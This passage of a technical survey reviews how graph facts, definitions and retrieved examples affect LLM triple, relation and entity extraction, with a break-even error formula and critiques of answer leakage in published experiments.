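An extractor with graph context draws on its parametric knowledge, the text and the graph, but only the text is evidence for a triple. Most research on conflicts between sources covers only parametric knowledge and a document in the prompt, and tests models by asking them questions. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes studies in which models often ignored context that conflicted with their parametric knowledge. Other experiments have found the opposite.

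*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first without a document, then with one containing either the right answer or an altered one. The right document raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47% to 94%. But when the models had answered correctly without a document and were then given a wrong one, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Models were less likely to adopt an altered value if it was far from the truth or if their confidence in their first answer was high. *ClashEval* deliberately includes many false documents, so these figures show how models respond to a bad document, not how often they receive one.

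Newer models have followed a plain statement even more readily than those tested in ClashEval. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. The models could not have answered some of these questions anyway. But when the prompt also repeated the model's earlier answer, GPT-5.5 still switched to the false one in 98% of the cases it had originally got right. The difference from ClashEval does not establish a trend, since many of ClashEval's altered values were absurd and its documents were longer.

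The set-up strongly affected how often models followed the false sentence, and the instructions mattered most. When the earlier answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 84% of the time. The rate was 95% for questions about the least-known third of subjects and 71% for the best-known third. All five models followed the false sentence almost every time when told to use only the document. When the models were told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

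Extraction should benefit from this tendency to follow the context, because the model is supposed to rely on the text. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that a conflict with memory had little effect when a model only had to copy out the sentence containing an answer. When the model had to interpret the passage and choose an answer based on it alone, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way. Triple extraction combines the two tasks, since a model can copy the names but must interpret the sentence to choose a relation. Memory is therefore more likely to interfere with relations than with names.

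*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on the reverse task, turning triples into text. Replacing true triples with false ones lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. There were exceptions, such as when the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620. The average drop was 0.18 when DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the outputs instead, but its scores agreed less well with human ratings.

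None of these four studies tested extraction when a graph triple contradicts the text. In that case, an instruction to follow the context does not specify which source to use, because both are in the prompt. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier findings that models given conflicting passages favor the one that matches their memory. A public graph and a model's memory will often agree, since both draw on sources such as Wikipedia. Together they could lead the model to override what the document states, such as the misprinted 2016 date for the Chiron purchase.

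### A break-even condition

A simple formula shows how the benefits and harms combine. Let e be the error rate without graph context, c the share of items for which the context is useful, f the share of errors that useful context fixes, and b the share of correct items that unhelpful context spoils. Then

new error rate = e − c·f·e + (1 − c)·b·(1 − e).

The second term is the errors removed and the third is the errors added. The following illustration uses the invented inputs c = 0.6, f = 0.5 and b = 0.05.

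| Model | Error rate without context | Errors removed | Errors added | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.400 | 0.120 | 0.012 | 0.292 |
| Strong | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.054 |

The same context removes 27% of the weak model's errors, net, but gives the strong model 8% more. The strong model has few errors to fix and many correct items to spoil. Context breaks even when the removed and added errors are equal, which happens at

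e = (1 − c)·b / (c·f + (1 − c)·b).

With these numbers, the break-even error rate is 0.02/0.32, or 6.25%. Graph context reduces a model's errors if its initial error rate is above this and increases them if it is below.

Solving the condition for b gives the amount of damage a system can tolerate. With the weak model, graph context would add as many errors as it removes if unhelpful context spoiled half of the correct items it touched. For the strong model, the limit is 3.9%, and it would be 1.8% at the 2.4% error rate that Shi and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.

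ClashEval gives measured values for a harsher case, in which every unhelpful document states a wrong answer. When GPT-4o's own answer was wrong, it adopted the right answer from 90% of the correct documents, so f is about 0.90. It abandoned 67% of its correct answers when the document was wrong, sometimes for a third answer that matched neither its own nor the document's, so b is about 0.67. Its error rate without documents was 53%. At these rates, documents would reduce errors if more than about 40% of them were correct. A model that followed documents just as readily but had a 5% error rate without them would need about 93% of them to be correct.

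### What the formula assumes

In extraction, even useful context can cause errors, which the formula doesn't count. A description that identifies the right Chiron can also lead the model to add the headquarters triple. If useful context turns 2% of the correct items it accompanies into errors, the strong model's new error rate rises from 5.4% to 6.5%, and the break-even point moves from 6.25% to 9.6%.

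It also sorts each item's context into useful or unhelpful, but real context is usually mixed. In *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023) found 60 Wikidata triples for the Poseidon entity in one question, most of them irrelevant to the question. In one dataset, 27% of the questions had more than 1,000 triples attached to their entities. One relevant triple may make the context useful while the others distract the model.

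The values of c, f and b may also differ between models. A strong model may already know what a public graph contains, which would lower f. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) found this pattern in clinical questions in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*. But a strong model may also be better at ignoring irrelevant triples, which would lower b and could make context worthwhile even at a low error rate. The formula also gives every error the same weight. If context recovers ten missed facts and adds ten unsupported ones, the total does not change, though a medical database might be worse off.

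The argument leads to several predictions that experiments can test:

- With the same texts and graph context, the reduction in errors should shrink as models improve, and some strong models should get worse. Equal relative gains for weak and strong models would count against this.
- Candidate descriptions and ontologies should reduce naming, type and label errors more than missed relations or reversals between entities of the same type.
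- Retrieved facts should raise recall and the number of unsupported triples together. Removing the target triple from the context should eliminate much of the gain in recall.
- Withholding unhelpful context should matter most for strong models. If b fell to zero in the example above, both models would lose 30% of their errors, and the strong model's error rate would drop to 3.5% instead of rising to 5.4%.
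- Context about private or recent entities should help more than context about famous ones, provided the graph covers them.
- Wrong graph facts should do more damage than irrelevant ones, which researchers can check by deliberately corrupting a graph.

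## Experiments with retrieved graph facts in triple and relation extraction

In tests, the effect of adding retrieved graph facts ranged from lowering F1 by about one point to raising it by 59, on a 100-point scale. The largest gains came with older models, in set-ups where the retrieved facts often contained the answer. In a 2026 test on GPT-5, graph facts alone made almost no difference, while labelled example sentences helped on two of three datasets.

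Some of these experiments test triple extraction. Others test only relation classification, in which the two entities are already marked and the model chooses their relation from a list that may include "no relation".

### Large gains on early models

Papaluca and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now several generations old, on two standard datasets for triple extraction. WebNLG has 703 mostly simple test sentences and 171 relation types. The NYT dataset has 5,000 test sentences from newspaper articles and 24 relation types. Its creators labelled it automatically by matching articles with Freebase, a public knowledge graph. The table gives F1 for GPT-4 and LLaMA-65b, an open model that Meta released in 2023.

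| Material in the prompt | LLaMA-65b, WebNLG | LLaMA-65b, NYT | GPT-4, WebNLG | GPT-4, NYT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.041 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Two fixed examples | 0.219 | 0.017 | 0.156 | 0.007 |
| Five retrieved triples | 0.377 | 0.243 | 0.394 | 0.096 |
| Five retrieved examples (sentence and triples) | 0.677 | 0.647 | 0.510 | 0.151 |

Retrieved triples raised LLaMA-65b's score by 34 points on WebNLG and 24 on NYT, compared with prompting with the instruction alone. Retrieved examples raised it much further, but the model still scored far below UniRel, a 2022 system trained on these datasets, which scored 0.947 on WebNLG and 0.937 on NYT.

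The instruction did not list the datasets' relation names, so a model could state the right fact in different words and get no credit. The NYT labels also cover only some of the relations in each sentence, and without training examples a model cannot infer which ones to extract. The scores near zero therefore do not show that the models misread the sentences, and part of the gain came from matching the dataset's wording and labelling conventions.

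GPT-4's weak results on NYT also support this. Papaluca and colleagues read its answers and found that it often paraphrased or expanded the names and relations in the retrieved material, which lowered its score. With five retrieved examples, text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model without chat training, scored 0.418 on NYT, compared with GPT-4's 0.151. The older model is unlikely to have understood the sentences better, but it kept closer to the wording it was given.

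Retrieved triples also narrowed the gap between small and large models. With five retrieved triples, the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 0.1 billion parameters, scored 0.249 on WebNLG. LLaMA-65b, which is several hundred times larger, scored lower with two fixed examples. On NYT, no model scored above 0.25 with retrieved triples. Since model size made so little difference, the score probably depends mostly on what the retriever found.

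### How much of the gain was answer leakage

The store of triples came from the same datasets as the test sentences, so the retriever often found the triples the model was meant to extract. Papaluca and colleagues checked whether the retrieved material contained each labelled triple from the test sentences. It contained more than half of them in most settings, and the share approached 70–80% on WebNLG.

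They then tested how well a program could score by picking retrieved triples at random. The program chooses a number between one and the largest number of triples in any sentence of the dataset, and draws that many of the retrieved triples. The program doesn't use the sentence itself, though the retriever used the sentence to find the candidates. With only a few triples retrieved, this random picker was competitive with LLaMA-65b on WebNLG, and the results on NYT were similar.

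The picker fell behind LLaMA-65b when the retriever supplied more triples. The picker's F1 varies roughly as (P/N)ⁿ, where N is the number of retrieved triples and P is the probability that they include the correct one. LLaMA-65b kept most of its score as N grew, so the model did contribute an ability to pick relevant triples out of a longer list.

To see how the score depended on P, Papaluca and colleagues kept 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the WebNLG store, chosen at random, and ran LLaMA-65b with each version. The scores lay close to a straight line:

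F1 ≈ 0.25P + 0.21,

where P is the probability that the correct triple is among the five retrieved. The line gives 0.21 when the answer is never there, which is about what the model scored with two fixed examples and no store. It gives 0.31 at P = 0.4 and 0.41 at P = 0.8. For retrieved examples, the line was F1 ≈ 0.55P + 0.21. A leaked answer was worth more than twice as much when it came with a sentence that expressed it.

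This supports the prediction that removing the target triple would eliminate much of the gain, but it is not a clean test. The line is based on five points, and the point at P = 0 comes from a prompt without retrieved material, not from one with relevant triples that lack the answer. Randomly shrinking the store removes helpful near-matches as well as exact answers. A cleaner test would delete only the exact answers.

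Papaluca and colleagues suggest that improving the graph and the retriever may help more than using a larger model, because F1 rose in proportion to P but only with the logarithm of model size. This advice applies when the graph already contains the facts the model has to extract. But people often run extraction to find facts the graph lacks, and for those P is zero.

In *Knowledge Base-enhanced Multilingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Sen and colleagues linked each pair of entities to Wikidata and looked up the relation between them. If Wikidata had one, the prompt asked the model only whether that relation held in the text. Otherwise, the model chose from the dataset's list of relations, as it did in the condition without Wikidata. The table shows F1 on DocRED, a set of English documents with 96 types of relation, and on the German part of REDFM, which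 has 32.

| Model | DocRED, without Wikidata | DocRED, with Wikidata | German, without Wikidata | German, with Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 22.45 | 62.52 | 10.03 | 69.39 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.00 | 27.24 | 0.00 | 51.53 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 62.79 | 73.90 | 67.86 | 81.97 |

Some of this gain comes from asking the model to confirm one suggested relation, which is easier than choosing among 96, whatever the source of the suggestion. Llama 2 scored zero when choosing from the list because its answers were too free-form, and a yes-or-no question largely avoids that problem.

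The datasets also favour Wikidata. DocRED was built from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and REBEL, a third dataset in the study, was also labelled using Wikidata links. Looking up a relation in Wikidata is therefore close to looking up the label itself. On DocRED pairs for which the lookup succeeded, GPT-3.5 was right 83.5% of the time, Flan-T5 84.4% and Llama 2 83.5%. On the remaining pairs, the figures were 22.7%, 49.5% and 0%. Models that differ so much there are unlikely to have reached nearly the same accuracy on the other pairs by reading the text equally well. The study does not report the accuracy of accepting every Wikidata relation without asking a model, which would be a useful control.

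### Gains that remain without the direct triple

One way to limit leakage is to delete any triple that directly connects the two entities in question. In *Analyzing the Influence of Knowledge Graph Information on Relation Extraction*, Möller and Usbeck (2025) did this for the sentence-level datasets to test whether the surrounding graph still helped a system classify relations.

Their system does not prompt a large language model. It combines two trained networks:

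1. A text encoder, such as BERT, reads the passage and gives every possible relation a score.
2. A graph network starts at the subject's node and passes information along the links for four rounds. The vector that reaches the object's node reflects the paths between the two entities, and the network uses it to give every relation a second score.
3. The system adds the two scores for each relation, p = p_text + p_graph, and bases its prediction on the totals.

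The results therefore show whether the graph contains useful information, but not whether a prompted model would use it well. The table compares the combined system with the text encoder alone and, where Möller and Usbeck report it, the graph network alone. In the Wiki-ZSL and FewRel tests, the relations did not occur in the training data, and the first column gives the number of relations the system had to choose from.

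| Dataset | Text only | Text and graph | Change | Graph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWIE (news documents) | 77.35 | 78.50 | +1.15 | 44.27 |
| Re-DocRED (documents) | 78.07 | 78.70 | +0.63 | 49.58 |
| BioRel (biomedical sentences) | 95.71 | 96.90 | +1.19 | 74.74 |
| Wiki-ZSL, 5 relations | 84.68 | 88.92 | +4.24 | – |
| Wiki-ZSL, 10 relations | 75.46 | 81.10 | +5.64 | – |
| Wiki-ZSL, 15 relations | 69.16 | 78.07 | +8.91 | 67.78 |
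| FewRel, 5 relations | 92.91 | 92.02 | −0.89 | – |
| FewRel, 10 relations | 84.24 | 86.63 | +2.39 | – |
| FewRel, 15 relations | 78.69 | 82.64 | +3.95 | – |

The graph helped most when the system had to distinguish many unfamiliar relations. With few relations, the text alone was usually enough, and the graph slightly worsened the result on FewRel with five relations.

Leaving in the direct triples, which leak the answer, did not raise the score further, and on Wiki-ZSL with 15 relations it lowered F1 from 78.07 to 76.25. Möller and Usbeck think the system came to rely on the direct link and made less use of the rest of the neighbourhood.

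Deleting the direct triple still leaves clues to the answer in the graph. Suppose a graph no longer contains (Novartis, acquired, Chiron) but still records that Novartis owns a vaccines division and that this division replaced Chiron. A network trained on many such paths could infer the acquisition without any text, a task called link prediction. On Wiki-ZSL with 15 relations, the graph network scored 67.78 without using the sentence, almost as high as the text encoder's 69.16. Some of the nine-point gain may therefore come from predicting the relation from the graph rather than from extracting it more accurately from the sentence.

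The results give mixed support to the prediction that strong systems should benefit less from the graph. On Wiki-ZSL, adding the graph closed 28%, 23% and 29% of the gap between the text-only score and a perfect score with 5, 10 and 15 relations, so the benefit did not shrink as the text-only score rose. On FewRel the benefit did shrink, from 19% of the gap with 15 relations to 15% with 10, and with 5 relations the graph widened the gap. BioRel goes against the prediction, because the text encoder was already right 96.69% of the time and the graph raised this to 97.93%, removing 37% of the remaining errors.

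Training may explain the BioRel result. Möller and Usbeck's system learned from labelled data how much weight to give the graph, which would reduce the damage from unhelpful facts. A model given graph facts in a prompt usually has no such training.

### Deciding whether the text states any relation

The gains on DWIE and Re-DocRED were small because the main difficulty, Möller and Usbeck found, was deciding whether the document expressed any relation between two entities, rather than which one. A document that mentions 20 entities has 380 ordered pairs, and the text states a relation for only some of them. Only 6% of the errors on Re-DocRED were confusions between one relation and another, so a graph that resolved all of them would still leave 94% of the errors.

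A graph is poorly suited to the harder decision of whether a document states a relation between two entities, because it records what is true, not what the document states. This is also why the graph network alone did much worse on documents, with F1 below 50, than on Wiki-ZSL, where every test pair has a relation.

Möller and Usbeck describe deleting direct triples only for the single-sentence datasets, so the small gains on documents may include some leakage. They also report an F1 score for Re-DocRED that ignores triples already in the training data. The graph raised this score from 76.97 to 77.70, so the gain did not come from memorised training facts.

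Adding the relations found by the text encoder to the graph before running the graph network raised F1 further, from 78.50 to 79.46 on DWIE but only from 78.70 to 78.83 on Re-DocRED. DWIE's documents are much longer, which may give the network more scattered facts to combine.

Mai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRA*, reached a similar result with a different trained system on the same two datasets. They looked up each name in Wikidata, kept every entry the name could refer to, and added any relations between those entries to a graph of the document. A filter trained on the labelled documents then scored each added relation so that the system could ignore irrelevant ones.

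| Version of the system | Re-DocRED | DWIE |
|---|---|---|
| Without Wikidata facts | 78.15 | 85.38 |
| With Wikidata facts, no filter | 78.28 | 85.61 |
| With Wikidata facts and filter | 79.25 | 86.40 |

Removing the Wikidata facts lowered scores by 1.10 points on Re-DocRED and 1.02 on DWIE. Most of that benefit depended on the filter, since removing the filter alone lowered scores by 0.97 and 0.79 points. With unfiltered facts, the system scored only 0.13 and 0.23 points higher than with no facts, about as much as the full system's scores varied between training runs (standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.22). Mai and colleagues also found that giving too much weight to the part of training that scores Wikidata facts lowered F1, and they suggest that some of those facts were wrong or conflicted with the document.

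These gains are small even though the system looked up direct relations between the entities, which could leak the correct answers. The lookup can only help if the system can identify which of those relations the document expresses. The filter learned to do this from thousands of labelled documents, which most users of a prompted model do not have.

### Graph facts compared with retrieved text

None of these experiments shows whether graph facts improve extraction more than retrieved text would. Any relevant material might help a model use the right terms or identify what to extract.

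Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2026) included a condition with text retrieval in *Knowledge-enhanced large language model construction for garlic cultivation using GraphRAG*. They used Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, to extract triples from 2,300 Chinese texts about growing garlic. Two researchers had labelled the correct triples in every text. The last two columns of the table show the errors per 100 reference triples, calculated from the published precision and recall.

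| Condition | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed triples | Wrong triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 66% | 40% | 49.8 | 60 | 21 |
| Text retrieval | 69% | 56% | 61.8 | 44 | 25 |
| GraphRAG | 75% | 68% | 71.3 | 32 | 23 |
| GraphRAG with refined prompts | 79% | 77% | 78.0 | 23 | 20 |

Text retrieval accounts for 12.0 of the 28.2 points gained, GraphRAG for 9.5, and the refined prompts for the remaining 6.7. The refined prompts contained worked examples and split the task into separate steps for finding entities, relations and triples. Worked examples alone raised GraphRAG's F1 to 74.1, and the separate steps alone to 75.2. Neither change requires a graph, so comparing the first row with the last overstates what the graph contributed.

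Missed triples fell by more than half, while the number of wrong triples hardly changed. Precision rose because the system found more correct triples. Someone who mainly wanted to keep unsupported facts out of a database would have gained little.

Leakage could explain much of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues built the graph by extracting triples from the same 2,300 texts they used for the test. The graph may therefore have contained triples from the text in the prompt, or close copies from other passages in the same four textbooks. They chose the worked examples from this collection too. The evaluation also accepted synonyms and equivalent relations, which is reasonable, but they do not say whether the people judging equivalence knew which system had produced each triple. They give confidence intervals for the system's answers to questions but not for its triples.

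The same system also shows how a graph can introduce an error. When asked where Xinhui Fire Garlic comes from, the system named Kaiping instead of Xinhui. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it confused the variety with Jinshan Fire Garlic, which has a similar name and comes from the same province.

Ming, Han and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison on a more recent model in *ANCHOR-RE*. They tested relation classification on three biomedical datasets with GPT-5 (the only version they specify is GPT-5 mini, from August 2025). They compared a plain prompt with prompts that added facts from a knowledge base, similar labelled sentences from the training data, or both. For SemRepGS, the facts came from UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies; for DDI, which covers drug interactions, they came from DrugBank; and for ChemProt, which covers chemicals and proteins, they came from the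 Comparative Toxicogenomics Database. The figures are micro-averaged F1, which pools all items before calculating the score.

| Material added | SemRepGS | DDI | ChemProt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.654 | 0.769 | 0.937 |
| Facts | 0.655 | 0.774 | 0.939 |
| Labelled sentences | 0.672 | 0.841 | 0.940 |
| Facts and labelled sentences | 0.662 | 0.839 | 0.941 |

Facts alone gave no statistically significant improvement on SemRepGS or DDI. Labelled sentences significantly improved scores on both, and adding facts to them slightly lowered the scores. On DDI, where this F1 equals accuracy, the plain prompt produced 231 errors per 1,000 items, compared with 226 with facts and 159 with labelled sentences. ChemProt left little room for improvement, because its test included only pairs that had a relation and the plain prompt was already right on 94% of them.

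The difference again comes from the decision about whether any relation exists. In DDI, 83% of the candidate pairs have no relation, as do 68% in SemRepGS, and GPT-5 asserted too many relations. With the plain prompt on SemRepGS, its recall was 0.844 but its precision was only 0.534, and adding the facts left precision unchanged. In the prompts for these two datasets, half of the labelled sentences were ones in which the annotators had found no relation. They showed the model how to tell when no relation exists, which facts about two drugs don't show.

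Ming and colleagues also reduced this error by checking the model's answers, which did not require a graph either. They had a model study the false relations it had asserted on training data and write rules for recognising them. A second prompt then applied the rules to each new prediction. With labelled sentences in the prompt, the check raised F1 on DDI from 0.841 to 0.881, the best result on that dataset. When the prompt also contained facts, F1 with the check was only 0.872.

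The knowledge base, UMLS, had a direct relation between the two entities for only 7.16% of the SemRepGS items, so c, the share of items with useful context in the break-even formula, was probably very small. The facts raised F1 from 0.705 to 0.713 on these items and left it unchanged on the rest. When every relation type counted equally, the gain on the covered items was larger, from 0.550 to 0.607, which suggests that the facts helped mainly with rare relations.

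Low coverage therefore explains only part of the result. Even on items where UMLS supplied a direct relation, which might have leaked the answer, the micro-averaged gain was less than one point, far below the gains Papaluca and colleagues measured on 2023 models. The datasets and tasks differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a better model, but we would expect a smaller gain if newer models have already learned the common facts and relation names.

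Results for the open model Qwen3-32B were similar but more varied. Facts alone lowered its micro-averaged F1 on SemRepGS, and it scored best on ChemProt with labelled sentences and no facts. On DDI, it scored best with facts, labelled sentences and the check combined, which raised F1 from 0.567 to 0.772. The weaker model had more room to improve on DDI, though most of the material that helped it there could have come from sources other than a graph.

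Labelled example sentences can produce very large gains without a graph. Dil, Arodz and McInnes (2026), in *Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification*, retrieved up to 35 of them for each item in GutBrainIE, a set of biomedical titles and abstracts. Qwen3-14B's F1, averaged over relation types, rose from 0.105 with no examples to 0.877 with 25, and most of the improvement came from the first ten. The number of answers outside the permitted list fell from 39 to at most one. When an experiment adds examples and graph facts together, attributing the gain to the graph could therefore be badly wrong.

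The benefit of examples also varied. Dil and colleagues compared the prompted model with a smaller system trained on each dataset. The prompted model did better on GutBrainIE and ChemProt, but worse on DDI. They suggest that examples help most when the labels name relationships that a model could work out from biomedical knowledge, and less when the labels depend on boundaries set by the annotation guidelines. Ming and colleagues found that examples improved results on DDI, but they compared the same model with and without examples, so the two findings do not conflict.

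The recent models that Chen and colleagues tested in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* invented little but differed in how much of the text they covered. GPT-5.4 extracted the most triples and had the highest accuracy, while GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite extracted fewer and missed more. If retrieved facts help models like these, it may be mainly by pointing to relations the models would otherwise miss. To test this, researchers would have to remove the answers from the graph and count how many unsupported triples the models added along with the ones they recovered.

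## Experiments with term definitions and candidate entities

Unlike retrieved triples, which show how two entities are connected, definitions and candidate lists show what a name means. Definitions raised GPT-4's F1 at recognising biomedical terms by about five points on a 100-point scale, but a 2026 thesis found that material from the same source usually lowered the scores of newer models. Looking up identifiers almost eliminated invented ones, though a model could still pick a real identifier that belonged to something else.

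These experiments test entity recognition (finding the names in a text and giving each a type), entity linking, or both. Nearly all use biomedical text.

### UMLS and the two-step method

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) connects the terms of more than 100 medical vocabularies by giving each concept one identifier and collecting the names the vocabularies use for it. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", for example, lead to the same entry. Many entries have a definition, and each belongs to one or more of 127 semantic types, such as "antibiotic". According to *Neighborhood-Aware Dual Biomedical Entity Linking* (2026), a linker may have to choose among as many as 3.1 million UMLS entities with 6.1 million synonyms.

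That is far too many to list in a prompt, so most systems first retrieve a few candidate entries and then have the language model choose one. Let R be the share of names for which the right entry is on the list, and S the share of those for which the model chooses it. Then

accuracy = R × S.

A better model can raise only S. If R is 0.65, even a model that always chose correctly would fail on 35% of the names.

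### Definitions for GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Munnangi and colleagues tested definitions with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all now long out of date. Their procedure has three steps.

1. The model extracts entities from the text without help.
2. An entity linker from the software package scispaCy matches biomedical terms in the text to UMLS entries and fetches their definitions.
3. A second prompt gives the model the definitions and asks it to revise its answer. It can add entities, remove them or change their types.

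In one example, a model that should list diseases returns BRCA1, then removes it when given a definition that describes it as a tumour suppressor gene.

The table shows F1 for GPT-4 without worked examples. To save money, Munnangi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 100 items from each dataset.

| Dataset | What the model extracts | Without definitions | With definitions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
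| CHEM | Chemicals and proteins | 62.1 | 67.1 | 8% |
| CDR | Chemicals and diseases | 70.9 | 76.2 | 7% |
| NCBI Disease | Diseases | 54.7 | 60.9 | 11% |
| MedMentions | Any biomedical concept | 47.1 | 51.9 | 10% |
| PICO | Populations, treatments and outcomes in trials | 7.3 | 9.2 | 27% |
| CHIA | Entry criteria for clinical trials | 16.4 | 20.9 | 27% |

The paper highlights an average relative gain of 15%. PICO and CHIA raise this average because their scores are very low to begin with, so a small improvement is a large percentage. The average relative gain on the other four datasets is 9%. The average absolute gain over all six is 4.6 points.

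Munnangi and colleagues tested whether a second attempt could improve the answers even without new information. They asked the models to review their extractions one entity at a time, with and without definitions. GPT-4's score rose on all six datasets with definitions, but without them it fell on four and rose by at most 1.6 points on the other two.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 improved little when they received all the definitions at once. They did better with one definition at a time, which raised GPT-3.5's score on CHEM from 48.6 to 56.4 but required many more calls to the model.

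Definitions still helped GPT-4 when the prompt also contained five labelled examples. F1 rose by 3.9 to 5.4 points on the first four datasets in the table, but it rose by only 1.3 points on CHIA and fell by 1.1 on PICO. Munnangi and colleagues chose the examples at random, so the test does not show whether definitions would also help when the examples closely resemble the text.

### Do the definitions themselves cause the gain?

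To find out, Munnangi and colleagues replaced the correct definitions with less relevant ones. They ran these tests on the datasets where definitions had helped each model most, and the table shows three of the four.

| Added to the second prompt | GPT-4, CDR | GPT-4, NCBI Disease | Llama 2, MedMentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first answer) | 70.9 | 54.7 | 26.0 |
| UMLS definitions of terms in the text | 76.2 | 60.9 | 35.6 |
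| Definitions of terms from another text in the dataset | 73.6 | 59.0 | 33.0 |
| The same, but leaving out the types to extract | 71.4 | 56.7 | 23.3 |
| Wrong definitions of terms in the text | 69.9 | 54.6 | 24.3 |
| Definitions of terms from another kind of document | 70.5 | 49.8 | 20.1 |
| Terms in the text, without definitions | 68.1 | 47.3 | 28.9 |
| Wikidata definitions of terms in the text | 72.9 | 57.5 | 32.6 |
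| Definitions written by GPT-4 | 69.2 | 54.8 | 25.3 |

Scores fell as the definitions became less relevant, and wrong definitions removed the whole gain. Munnangi and colleagues conclude that the models were using the content of the definitions.

But in the third row, definitions of terms from a different text still produced between half and three quarters of the gain. They could not explain the terms the model was reading, except any that occurred in both texts. They may instead have shown the model what counts as a disease or a chemical in the dataset, as labelled examples do. Only 2.0 to 2.6 points of the gain depended on the definitions matching the text, and with 100 test items a difference that small could be due to chance. Munnangi and colleagues say they are unsure why the unrelated definitions helped.

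The linker could also have revealed answers by marking which words are biomedical terms. This is a particular risk on MedMentions, because its labels are UMLS concepts. The terms alone raised Llama 2's score there by 2.9 points, compared with 9.6 for terms with definitions. On the two disease and chemical datasets, the terms alone lowered GPT-4's score.

Definitions that GPT-4 wrote did not help either model. This result supports the idea that a graph is most useful when it contains information the model cannot produce from its own parametric knowledge. It also suggests that definitions will help less as models learn more of what UMLS contains.

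### Medication names in clinical notes

A bare list of terms worked much better in a study of medication records. In *Document-level Clinical Entity and Relation Extraction via Knowledge Base-Guided Generation*, Bhattarai, Oh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to extract drugs together with details such as dosage, frequency and side effects. They used a program called MetaMap to match words in each text to UMLS concepts, then added only the concepts in three drug-related categories to the prompt as possible medications.

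They compared this with the same kind of prompt without the list, and with standard RAG, which splits UMLS into chunks and fetches those most similar to the prompt. The n2c2 dataset contains 303 hospital discharge summaries, and ADE contains published case reports. The figures are F1 scores.

| Added to the prompt | GPT-3.5, n2c2 | GPT-4, n2c2 | GPT-3.5, ADE | GPT-4, ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
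| Examples and standard RAG | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Examples and matched medications | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

On ADE, GPT-4's precision was already 1.0, so it improved only by finding more pairs. The share it missed fell from 30% to 11%. Standard RAG did worse. Bhattarai and colleagues suggest that the chunks it retrieved may not have covered the drugs in the text, but say this hypothesis needs more testing.

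The filter probably explains why a list of names helped here but not in the tests by Munnangi and colleagues. A list containing only medications shows the model what to extract, whereas a list of every biomedical term can lead it to return genes and procedures as diseases. The medication list also adds few facts from outside the text, so it is less likely than retrieved triples to cause unsupported additions. Bhattarai and colleagues give "ASA" (aspirin), "Cipro" and "Plavix" as names that the GPT models missed without help, though current models probably know all three.

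### When the vocabulary does not fit

Monajatipoor, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs in Biomedical*, tested a similar method called DiRAG, in which the language model itself selects what to look up by listing every word that might be a medical entity. The system fetches information about each word from UMLS, such as a definition, and adds it to the prompt. The model then extracts the entities.

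The researchers also tried adding 16 labelled examples instead, chosen at random or for their similarity to the text. The table gives GPT-4's F1 for whole names.

| Dataset | Plain prompt | With UMLS (DiRAG) | 16 random examples | 16 similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2B2 (clinical notes) | 46.3 | 53.1 | 67.7 | 81.7 |
| NCBI Disease | 55.7 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 79.3 |
| BC2GM (genes) | 52.1 | 51.1 | 59.2 | 71.9 |

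UMLS information raised the score by 5 to 7 points on the two medical datasets and lowered it slightly on genes. GPT-3.5's score on genes fell much more, from 38.6 to 30.5. Monajatipoor and colleagues attribute this to UMLS covering medical terms better than genetic ones. They expect a more suitable knowledge base to help but did not test one.

Similar examples helped several times as much as UMLS information. They require labelled data, which a new project may not have, but even random examples did better than the UMLS lookup on all three datasets. As with relation classification, much of the difficulty seems to be learning what the annotators marked.

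### UMLS compared with PubMed text

*LLM for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Tripathi, 2026), a master's thesis, reports less encouraging results for UMLS on newer models. Tripathi tested LLaMA-70B, Qwen-35B and GPT-5 on NCBI Disease and MedMentions, two of the datasets on which definitions had helped GPT-4. Each model first picked out candidate terms, then refined its answer using context from either UMLS or PubMed, a database of biomedical articles.

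Text from PubMed consistently raised F1 or left it unchanged. UMLS material lowered it in nearly all configurations. The thesis defence notice reports both results, while the abstract Tripathi later published mentions only the PubMed result. Neither gives the size of the changes.

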